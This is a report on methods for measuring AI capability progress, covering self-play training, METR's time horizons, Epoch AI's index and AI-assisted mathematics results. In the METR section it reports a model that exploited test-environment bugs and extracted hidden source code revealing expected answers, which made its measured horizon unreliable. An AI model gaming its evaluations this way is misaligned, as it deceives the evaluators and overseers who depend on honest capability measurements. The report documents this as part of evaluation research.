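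However, OMNI-EPIC uses the same kind of judgement to choose its tasks. Faldor and colleagues found that it scored higher on ANNECS-OMNI than a version without that filter, but this is to be expected when a method selects tasks for the quality being measured. A task can also be interesting without being harder than earlier ones.

The verdicts on whether the robot has solved a task are uncertain too. They come from a program written by the language model, and 50 human participants agreed with it 72.7 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether people would find the same tasks interesting. The count rose throughout the five training runs, but the runs were short. In one, the agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6.

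### A frozen model as a yardstick

*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematics. A single language model alternates between writing problems as a teacher and solving them as a student, starting from the question "What is 1+1?". There is no outside verifier, so the student attempts each problem several times and its most common answer becomes the reference answer. The solve rate is the share of attempts that agree with it.

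The teacher earns a reward for problems with a solve rate between 0.5 and 0.9, with the highest reward at 0.7. It also earns rewards for problems that need long solutions or are unlike earlier ones. As the student improves, the teacher has to write harder problems to keep the solve rate in this range. The student's solve rate on these problems therefore stays near 0.7 throughout training and does not measure its progress.

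Kwan and colleagues therefore measured the problems' difficulty with a frozen copy of the starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its solve rate rose from 0.48 to 0.58 by step 80, then fell to 0.32 by step 200. The problems apparently became easier at first, while the teacher learned to write solvable ones, and then much harder. Human annotators who ranked problems from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest) saw the same pattern, with average ranks of 3.4, 3.0 and 3.8 at steps 0, 100 and 200.

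The gap between 0.7 and 0.32 probably overstates how much the model learned. The method favours problems on which the current model's attempts happened to agree, and new attempts by the same model would agree somewhat less often. But this selection effect is present throughout training, so it doesn't explain why the frozen model's rate fell.

Faulty problems are a greater concern, because they can look like hard ones. The annotators judged fewer than half of the problems valid at the start but 47 of 50 at step 200, so a growing share of faulty problems can't explain the fall either. A valid problem can still have a wrong reference answer, and the answers of GPT-5, a much stronger model, matched only 71 percent of the reference answers.

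Kwan and colleagues also ran versions that allowed lower solve rates:

| Lowest rewarded solve rate | GPT-5's solve rate | GPT-5 agrees with reference answer | Student's average on maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 70.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.3 | 81.4% | 52.3% | 27.8% |
| 0.1 | 78.3% | 42.3% | 26.0% |

Many of the last version's problems were broken, and its student learned the least, yet this version would look the most advanced if judged only by how often GPT-5 solved its problems. A frozen-model check therefore needs both separate evidence that the problems are sound and a test from outside the system.

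On seven public mathematics tests, OpenSIR raised the model's average from 25.6 to 29.6 percent. On five difficult tests, the trained model beat the starting model at every attempt limit from 8 to 256, and its lead did not shrink as the limit rose. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse for ordinary RLVR. In a single longer run, the average reached 33.5 percent at step 300 but then stayed at about 33 percent until step 500, while the problems became less varied.

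*π-Play* (2026) includes a similar check on a model that learns to answer questions by searching. The student saved at training step 50 scored 57.1 on questions that the examiner wrote at step 50, but 45.1 on those from step 150, so the questions had become harder for that student. To find out whether later students learned to answer them, an evaluator can also test every saved student on every saved set of questions. If the students improved, later ones will score higher than earlier ones on the same questions.

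Researchers can also test problem-writing separately. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a new solver from the same base model on each problem-writer's questions, then compares the solvers on a public test. The solver trained on questions from the paper's own problem-writer scored higher. This comparison measures how useful the questions are for learning, which their difficulty alone doesn't show.

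### Why self-play levels off

Training a model on problems, answers or opponents that it generates itself is called self-play. In its review of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats instability as the central finding. Gains often stop within a few rounds:

- In *EvoCoT* (2025), models write their own reasoning for questions with known answers. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 51.2 to 53.5 on average, then slipped to 52.9.
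- *Tool-R0* (2026) trains models to use software tools on tasks they generate. Smaller models peaked around the third of five rounds, but a model with 3 billion parameters was still improving at the end.
- *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports six rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, which stopped improving after the third.

The number of rounds is not comparable between methods, because the amount of training in a round can vary widely. The methods may also stop for different reasons. The last of these methods works by imitation, so its theory predicts an upper limit. In *Tool-R0*, model size seems to matter.

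Another possible cause is repetition that the usual checks miss. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes problems that are worded differently but require the same reasoning. A system that compares problems only within the current batch can also cycle through the same few types from round to round. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that problem-writers stagnate early and that standard measures of varied wording don't detect this.

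*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead blames the reward. Most systems reward the problem-writer for problems that the solver finds difficult but not impossible. Over a long run, the problem-writer learns to make problems difficult by making them messy. In a formal mathematics experiment that used only this kind of reward, more than 80 percent of the generated theorems had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or". These theorems were hard to prove but taught the solver little.

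The remedy is a third role, the guide, which scores each generated problem for clarity and for relevance to a target problem that the solver has not yet solved. The problem-writer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. A messy problem with a difficulty score of 0.75 and a guide score of 0.2 earns 0.15, while an easier but clearer one with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 earns 0.45.

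An experiment on guided self-play measured progress on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, so the system couldn't improve its score by inventing easier ones. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at every theorem, and the researchers counted the theorems it had proved at least once so far. Guided self-play passed the estimated limit of the best ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. Its own estimated limit was 7 percent higher, and refitting the curve to parts of the data changed the estimate by only about 1 percent.

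After 200 rounds, the small model had also proved more theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts. That comparison is much less fair, because the small model had made 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. The training material also included the fixed set, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on new theorems.

### A fresh exam for a system that writes its own problems

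Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested a system whose problems always have correct answers. The task is to predict what a short program in the language Lua prints, and the Lua interpreter, which runs the program, supplies the answer. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model writes programs and predicts the output of each one four times.
2. Programs with at least one wrong prediction join a pool, together with their true outputs.
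3. Schröder trains the starting model, Qwen3-4B, from scratch on the whole pool, and the resulting model writes the programs for the next round.

"From scratch" here means that each round trains a new adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the starting model. The pool held 300 programs after one round, 900 after two and 2,100 after three. Schröder repeated the procedure in four lineages that differed only in their random seeds. The models had to answer without written reasoning.

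The model wrote programs and tried to predict their outputs. In the first round, 84 to 93 percent of these programs went into the pool; by the third, 47 to 54 percent did. The model may have become better at predicting outputs, or it may have written easier programs.

Schröder first measured progress on an exam of 889 programs that the starting model had failed in all four attempts. In a repeat test, the starting model answered 12 of them correctly. After three rounds, the four lineages answered between 192 and 241 correctly. Every lineage improved significantly in every round, which met Schröder's preregistered criterion for success.

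The results on a fresh exam were less impressive. It contained 2,340 new programs, drawn after training and not selected by how any model had performed:

| Model | Training programs | Correct on fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| Round 3 data, new random seed | 2,100 | 16.9% |
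| Trained once on the starting model's own programs | 900 | 12.4% |
| Trained once on the starting model's own programs | 2,100 | 14.6% |
| Starting model with written reasoning | None | At least 47.3% |

Accuracy doubled over three rounds, but the first round produced no measurable improvement. On the fresh exam, the model trained in that round answered about 3.8 percent of the programs the starting model had missed (roughly 82) and missed about 37 percent of those the starting model had answered (roughly 72). An exam made up only of programs the starting model had missed would have shown the gains but not the losses.

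Retesting the starting model could not have revealed this, because it still answered only 12 of the 889 selected programs correctly. Any change to a model's parameters changes which programs it happens to get right, so an exam built from one version's failures favours every other version. But selection may not explain the whole first-round gain on the original exam, which was about 12 points, compared with 3.8 among the missed programs on the fresh exam. The original exam used only 25 program templates and the fresh one used 78, so training may have helped with a few types of program.

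Schröder had also used the original exam in three earlier series of experiments and adjusted the method after each. A method adjusted this way can suit that exam particularly well, even if the model never trains on the exam's questions.

### Seed noise and matched data

To measure the effect of chance in training, Schröder retrained each third-round model on the same data with a new random seed. The average hardly changed, but individual answers did. In one lineage, the retrained model answered 87 programs that the original had missed, and missed 57 that the original had answered. This difference would have passed the registered test for progress (p = 0.008). A highly significant difference between two trained models is therefore not enough to show that the training method works, and averages over several seeds are better evidence.

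The matched-data control tests whether the repeated rounds helped. Schröder trained the starting model once on 2,100 programs that it had written and mispredicted itself, instead of letting improved models write new ones. This gave 14.6 percent, against 16.7 percent for the three rounds. The 2.1-point difference has an interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so it is unclear whether the rounds helped. They also used 57 percent more training steps. The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own problems when an interpreter supplies the answers, but it does not show that a better model writes more useful problems.

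### How the answering rules affect the result

When Schröder let the untrained starting model write out its reasoning, it answered at least 47.3 percent of the fresh exam correctly, a minimum because 372 of its replies ran out of their 8,192-token limit. When only a direct answer is allowed, the rise from 8.3 to 16.7 percent after training is real progress. But the untrained model is almost three times as accurate when it can reason at length as the trained model is when it answers directly. The training may only have improved direct answers on programs that the starting model could already handle by reasoning.

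A model can also learn the format of a test. In the earliest experiments, Schröder found that gains on the system's own test questions came mostly from adapting to the way the questions were asked. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in *Phantom Gains*, where a fixed limit on answer length made their most effective training method look the most destructive. This happened because the model's writing style had changed and more of its answers hit the limit.

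Xu and colleagues also measured how much a model appears to improve without training. They gave Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of 60 competition problems, then repeated the test. In the second test, it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first, each exactly once. The usual rule requires only one success, so 28 percent of the unsolved problems would count as newly within reach. The average over all 110 comparisons between eleven such tests was 17.6 percent. Requiring two successes reduced the average to 5.8 percent.

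Repeated tests disagreed even with random sampling turned off, mainly because the server processed many requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. On 200 easier problems with one answer each, the untrained model seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9 between tests.

Xu and colleagues therefore pooled the eleven tests into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and compared each trained model with it. Distillation from a stronger model produced significant gains on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the starting model had solved at most five times. Three forms of self-training, in which the model learned from its own selected answers, produced gains on 0 to 2 of them. Self-training also produced losses on 88 to 106 of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, compared with 8 for an untrained model. The comparison was inconclusive for the ten problems that the starting model had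 never solved.

The self-training runs were short, with three rounds of 256 problems. They give little reason to expect that a model will reach harder problems just by learning from its own answers, but they don't rule it out for longer training or for systems that write new problems.

### Agents that keep their own tools and notes

An agent can also improve without any change to its model. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (*Agent Plasticity*, 2026) froze the models' weights and let agents save files of Python tools, strategies and notes for later copies of themselves. Every game began with an empty context, so an agent could use earlier experience only through these files.

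In the harder of two chess settings, the agent plays 16 training games per round, reviews them and revises its files. At each checkpoint, it also plays 24 held-out games, 12 against opponents in the training difficulty range and 12 against stronger ones. It never sees the held-out results when it revises its files. The opponents' strength is fixed, so scores from different rounds are comparable, which they would not be if the agent played against itself.

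Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5's held-out score in this setting rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5's from 25.0 to 66.4. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9. The final figures are averages over the last five checkpoints. Fable 5's starting score comes from only 12 games, so its 36-point rise has a standard error of up to about 15 points. Several other models hardly improved, and a few got worse.

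Gains against stronger opponents are better evidence that a system has learned to solve harder problems. These gains were generally smaller or less consistent in chess, but they were clear in small-board Go and Hex. Fable 5 went from 0 to 50 percent against stronger opponents in Go, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 28 to 78 percent in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board.

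Progress could also reverse. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially in Go, then dropped sharply at the last checkpoint because of an error in a tool it had made. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well in Hex, got worse at NetHack, a long dungeon game, but Claude Opus 5.5 raised its NetHack score from about 2,000 to 6,000 points over 40 rounds.

Singh and colleagues define *plasticity* as the gain in held-out score per unit of learning cost:

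plasticity = (score now − score at start) / cost of training games and file revisions

An agent that improves from 40 to 70 at a cost of $200 has a plasticity of 150 points per $1,000. Plasticity falls if the agent keeps spending after it has stopped improving. For their main comparison, Singh and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the scores and measure plasticity up to the point where the agent has made 90 percent of its gain. Averaged over chess, Go and Hex, the results were:

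| Agent | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 |

Fable 5 reached the highest final level, but each point cost far more than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Plasticity therefore measures how cheaply an agent improves, not the difficulty of the tasks it can eventually do. Plasticity also depends on the provider's prices, so a price cut would raise the score even if the agent learned no faster.

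Whether saved tools count as frontier movement depends on what the budget includes. A program that searches through possible moves lets an agent examine many more positions without writing more tokens. If the evaluator counts only tokens, the agent has reached a higher level within the same budget, but if the budget also includes the program's computation, some of the gain comes from using more computation.

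Some systems can change more than their files. Schröder mentions STOP, which rewrites the program that carries out the improvement, and "hyperagents", in which one agent modifies another. An evaluator can compare the first and last versions of such a system on the same unseen tasks with equal budgets, but would also need to control for the effort spent on rewriting. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate the value of experience from the value of the computation used to develop the files. A control could give an agent the same money to write tools and notes without playing any training games.

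## Trends across released models

Outsiders studying whether commercial AI is learning to solve harder problems have only the finished models, which companies release every few months, often with new tools and larger budgets. They can't save every checkpoint or keep the budget constant, as researchers who train their own systems can. Two groups have built long records from the released models. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index.

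### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed human working time as the scale of difficulty. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half of the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

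1. METR pays professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and security, to do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
2. The model runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. It makes six attempts at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. METR's staff check the runs for cheating and fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time.
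4. The horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent.
5. A straight line through the logarithms of the record horizons, plotted by release date, gives the doubling time.

With t for human time, h for the 50 percent horizon and β for the steepness, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and the 80 percent horizon is h / 4^(1/β). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 percent success (with an interval from 5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours for 80 percent. If both figures described one model, β would be 2/3. That model would complete 68 percent of four-hour tasks and still manage 31 percent of 40-hour ones. Its ceiling at the 70 percent standard would be 3.4 hours.

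As Ord found, success falls off more slowly than a constant risk of failure would imply. With a constant risk, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, rather than the observed eighth. One reason is that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty for AI. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Extra attempts would help with the tasks it sometimes solved. They might also help with some it never solved, because six failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 39 percent.

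The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. If developers had only made models more reliable on short tasks, the 80 percent horizon would have grown faster than the 50 percent horizon, and the curve of success rate against task length would have become steeper. Instead, the whole curve moved towards longer tasks.

### Doubling times and long tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, with 95 percent intervals where available:

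| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 4.6 in a year, and one of 131 days multiplies it by 6.9. Most of this difference comes from the change in tasks. When METR reassessed the same models with the enlarged collection, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, so measured progress became faster. METR suspects that the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

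The newest figures come from METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon, or the length of the tasks models can complete, now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

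Before this update, METR had warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The enlarged collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes had an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. In March 2026, METR added that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

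Cheating made the estimates less certain still. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores such runs:

| Runs with cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
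|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50 percent for a strong model.

Very high reliability can't yet be measured, for a different reason. In January 2026, METR estimated that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with errors in far fewer than one percent of them. If broken tasks capped every score at 98 percent, every model would have a 99 percent horizon of zero. Existing measurements therefore cover 50 and 80 percent reliability, and provide little evidence about the higher reliability that an unsupervised system would need.

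### How much a doubling means

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example because METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

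The same proportional increase in human task time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily with the logarithm of time outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 began at about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth in those two years took little improvement in ability, and each doubling since then represents more progress.

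### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index infers a difficulty scale from test scores. It uses the version of item response theory with discrimination values, which Epoch AI calls slopes, but treats a whole test as a single item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out this method.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Methodology* compares two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. The same model should go only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

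In data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 162.5 points (90 percent interval 159.3 to 165.8), just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7. Their intervals overlap so much that the order means little. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first *reasoning models* appeared, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. A model that scores 50 percent on ARC-AGI would be expected to score 95 percent with 14 more points and 78 percent with 6 more.

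A single score can hide whether a model began to solve harder problems or only got better at those already within reach. In the simplest form of item response theory, two models that get the same number of answers right on the same test receive the same ability estimate. Versions A and B in the five-level example would be tied, although only B began to solve level 4. Epoch AI's index uses slopes that differ between tests, but it still reduces each model to a single number.

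Models can't keep improving for several years on tests they have nearly mastered, so a sustained rise in scores has to come from tests on which earlier models did badly. The long trend is therefore good evidence that models now solve harder problems, while a gain of two or three points between successive releases is much weaker evidence.

### Tests for a change in slope

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined mathematics score and a score from WeirdML V2. It compared eight curve shapes and found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted later results on the first three measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

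An Epoch AI analysis of earlier data estimated that the index began to accelerate in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and that METR's time horizon began to accelerate in October 2024. The estimated date evidently depends on the method, so inferring a cause from it is risky.

The two records show similar rates of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noticed that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, that gives a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. The match gives each record only limited support, because the 5-point rule came from many of the same models. Both records also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and therefore train with RLVR, so they would still agree if training had helped much less elsewhere.

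Tests suggest that it has helped less with work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In November, Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own office, according to its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. These tests measure the models' current ability, not how fast they are improving, so a slower trend in such work is still a guess.

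### The falling cost of a fixed score

The price of reaching a fixed score measures progress on problems already within reach, almost by definition, because an evaluator picks a score that some model has already reached and tracks the cheapest way to reach it again. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimates that this price falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

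That second example is a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year, so rates vary widely around the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary just as much. In one, the price of tokens at a constant level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. In another, the cost of passing MATH 500 fell 24.5-fold a year, but the cost of passing the harder AIME 2024 fell only 3.2-fold.

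Lower prices can count as frontier movement if the budget is a sum of money. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts and a verifier can pick out the correct answer. If the price of an attempt falls 13-fold, the money that paid for one attempt now pays for 13, and the chance of a solution rises to 12 percent. An evaluator who defines the budget as one attempt would see no change.

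### One band of research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers the research tasks that the company's own staff hand to its agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23 percent unaided in March and an estimated 46 percent in October. A doubling in seven months is a large improvement, but it leaves open what happened to longer tasks. In this table only the column for two to four hours is real:

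| | Under 2 hours | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | Over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 75 | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| October, case A | 95 | 46 | 5 | 0 |
| October, case B | 78 | 46 | 30 | 15 |

At the 50 and 70 percent standards, the ceiling stays below two hours in every row. At 20 percent, it stays the same in case A but rises to the four-to-eight-hour band in case B. OpenAI's two figures are compatible with both cases.

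The mix of tasks could also have changed. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. If staff gave them equal numbers of each, the average would be 52 percent. If four fifths of the tasks were monitoring, the average would be 68 percent, even if the agents were no better at either job. Staff who trust the agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the average. OpenAI could settle this by keeping a fixed sample of tasks from March and running every later model on it.

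### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

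perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Unlike test scores, perplexity requires no pass mark or supply of harder questions, and it responds to small improvements. The evaluator runs the model once over a text, without tools, retries or written reasoning, so a company can't improve the result by spending more per task.

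Companies would have to agree on the units first, because perplexity is calculated per token and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each need 800 bits to encode the same 1,000 characters. If one divides the text into 200 tokens, its perplexity is 2^4, or 16. If the other divides it into 250, its perplexity is 2^3.2, or about 9.2, although both predict the text equally well. Bits per character would be a fairer measure, since both models would score 0.8.

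The larger problem is that most words in most texts are routine, so a model's average performance at predicting them reveals little about the hardest problems it can solve. *The Coverage Principle* showed that better prediction can even come with a lower chance of a correct solution. RLVR, in turn, can improve a model's solutions without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is particularly strong because a limit on perplexity would restrain pretraining but leave RLVR, better tools and longer reasoning almost unrestricted, and these changes coincided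 with the faster trend since 2024. Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of difficult tasks, but only for tracking pretraining.

### Changed tests and better tools

Leaked test problems can make a new model look better than it is, while faulty marking lowers every score. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that developers long used to compare models, had both flaws. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct programs.

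A fresh exam solves the first difficulty and an audit solves the second, but correcting a test makes its old scores no longer comparable with new ones. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes how Epoch AI corrected its collection of very hard mathematics problems. Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed about the same, and Epoch AI reran a selection of earlier models on the corrected test.

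A better scaffold can also raise a score. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new setup. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old setup, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in the new one. Such differences are small compared with the growth from several years of doublings, but they matter when two models have similar scores. The software company MindStudio points out that GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 relied on an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart had been tested under less favorable conditions. Testers could give old and new models the same tools, but a tool built for the new model may not suit the old one.

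### Training or spending

METR does not hold the budget constant. It picks a suitable scaffold for each model and checks that the model had enough tokens, which is sensible for finding out what a model can do. But frontier movement, as defined here, requires an unchanged budget, and METR's trend combines better models with larger budgets. So does the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows an invented pair of models, with success rates in percent:

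| | Old budget | New budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 55 | 75 |

The public typically sees a score of 40 at the first release and 75 at the second. The new training accounts for 15 of the 35 points gained when measured at the old budget, and 25 when measured at the new one. Both figures are correct, because the training also made the model better at using a long attempt. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning plausibly has this effect, so there may be no single answer to how much of the gain came from training, even with complete data.

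Public data rarely contain the other two cells. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months, so there is no period when only one of them changed. WeirdML V2, the measure that showed no acceleration, comes closest to a fixed budget because it allows five submissions and no outside tools. Its result would fit the view that larger budgets caused the acceleration elsewhere, but Epoch AI offers another explanation, that recent training did not focus on this kind of task. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a modest change.

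Developers can make the comparison easier by reporting the resources used to reach each score. OpenAI reported simulated task times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. More time per task therefore can't explain GPT-6 Astra's higher score, although it could have used more computation per minute.

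A full answer would need curves of success against tokens and money for the old and new models on the same tasks, with separate curves for each level of difficulty. An evaluator can measure the new model's curves by running it under different budget caps. Evaluators have to test the old model before the company withdraws it. METR had to leave some models out of its enlarged record because they were no longer available.

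## Solved open problems as evidence

Test questions leak into training data, and models eventually master most of the ones that don't. No model can have memorised the answer to an open problem, because nobody knows it, and when models solve some open problems, there is no shortage of harder ones. In mathematics, a program called Lean can also check every step of a formal proof, so an evaluator can be sure a solution is correct before anyone has understood it.

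djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked AI models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Over those years, AI has clearly learned to solve harder problems. A single solution is weaker evidence of such progress, because companies rarely test whether earlier systems could have solved the same problem with the same budget.

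These six results from 2026 differ widely in what the AI contributed:

| Result | How long it had stood | Method | Computation and human direction | Judgement of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve rank record raised from at least 29 to at least 32 | Since 2024, after decades of searching | Known since 2006 | People using AI searched about 10^19 curves | No new idea about ranks |
| RSA factoring record raised from 829 to 896 bits | Since 2020 | Known, in existing software | One person with an AI agent for each record | Engineering, not new mathematics |
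| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | A prize problem since 2000 | Origin disputed | 10,000 agents for 88 hours, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians | Experts already thought a solution was near |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force | Decades | One of the expected routes | Two mathematicians with heavy use of AI | Expected strategy, carried through |
| VP ≠ VNP | Since the late 1970s | Known tools, newly combined | Internal models at two companies | Far beyond earlier techniques |
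| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | Since the 19th century | Seems to draw on much of modern number theory | One mathematician with an internal model | Too early to judge |

### Records set with known methods

An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points they need to generate all these solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a maximum rank.

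In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard discovered that slicing a particular surface in the right way produces curves of very high rank, and found one of rank at least 28. Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, describes what followed. Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and three curves of rank at least 32 are now known. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed only days to beat a record that had taken people years.

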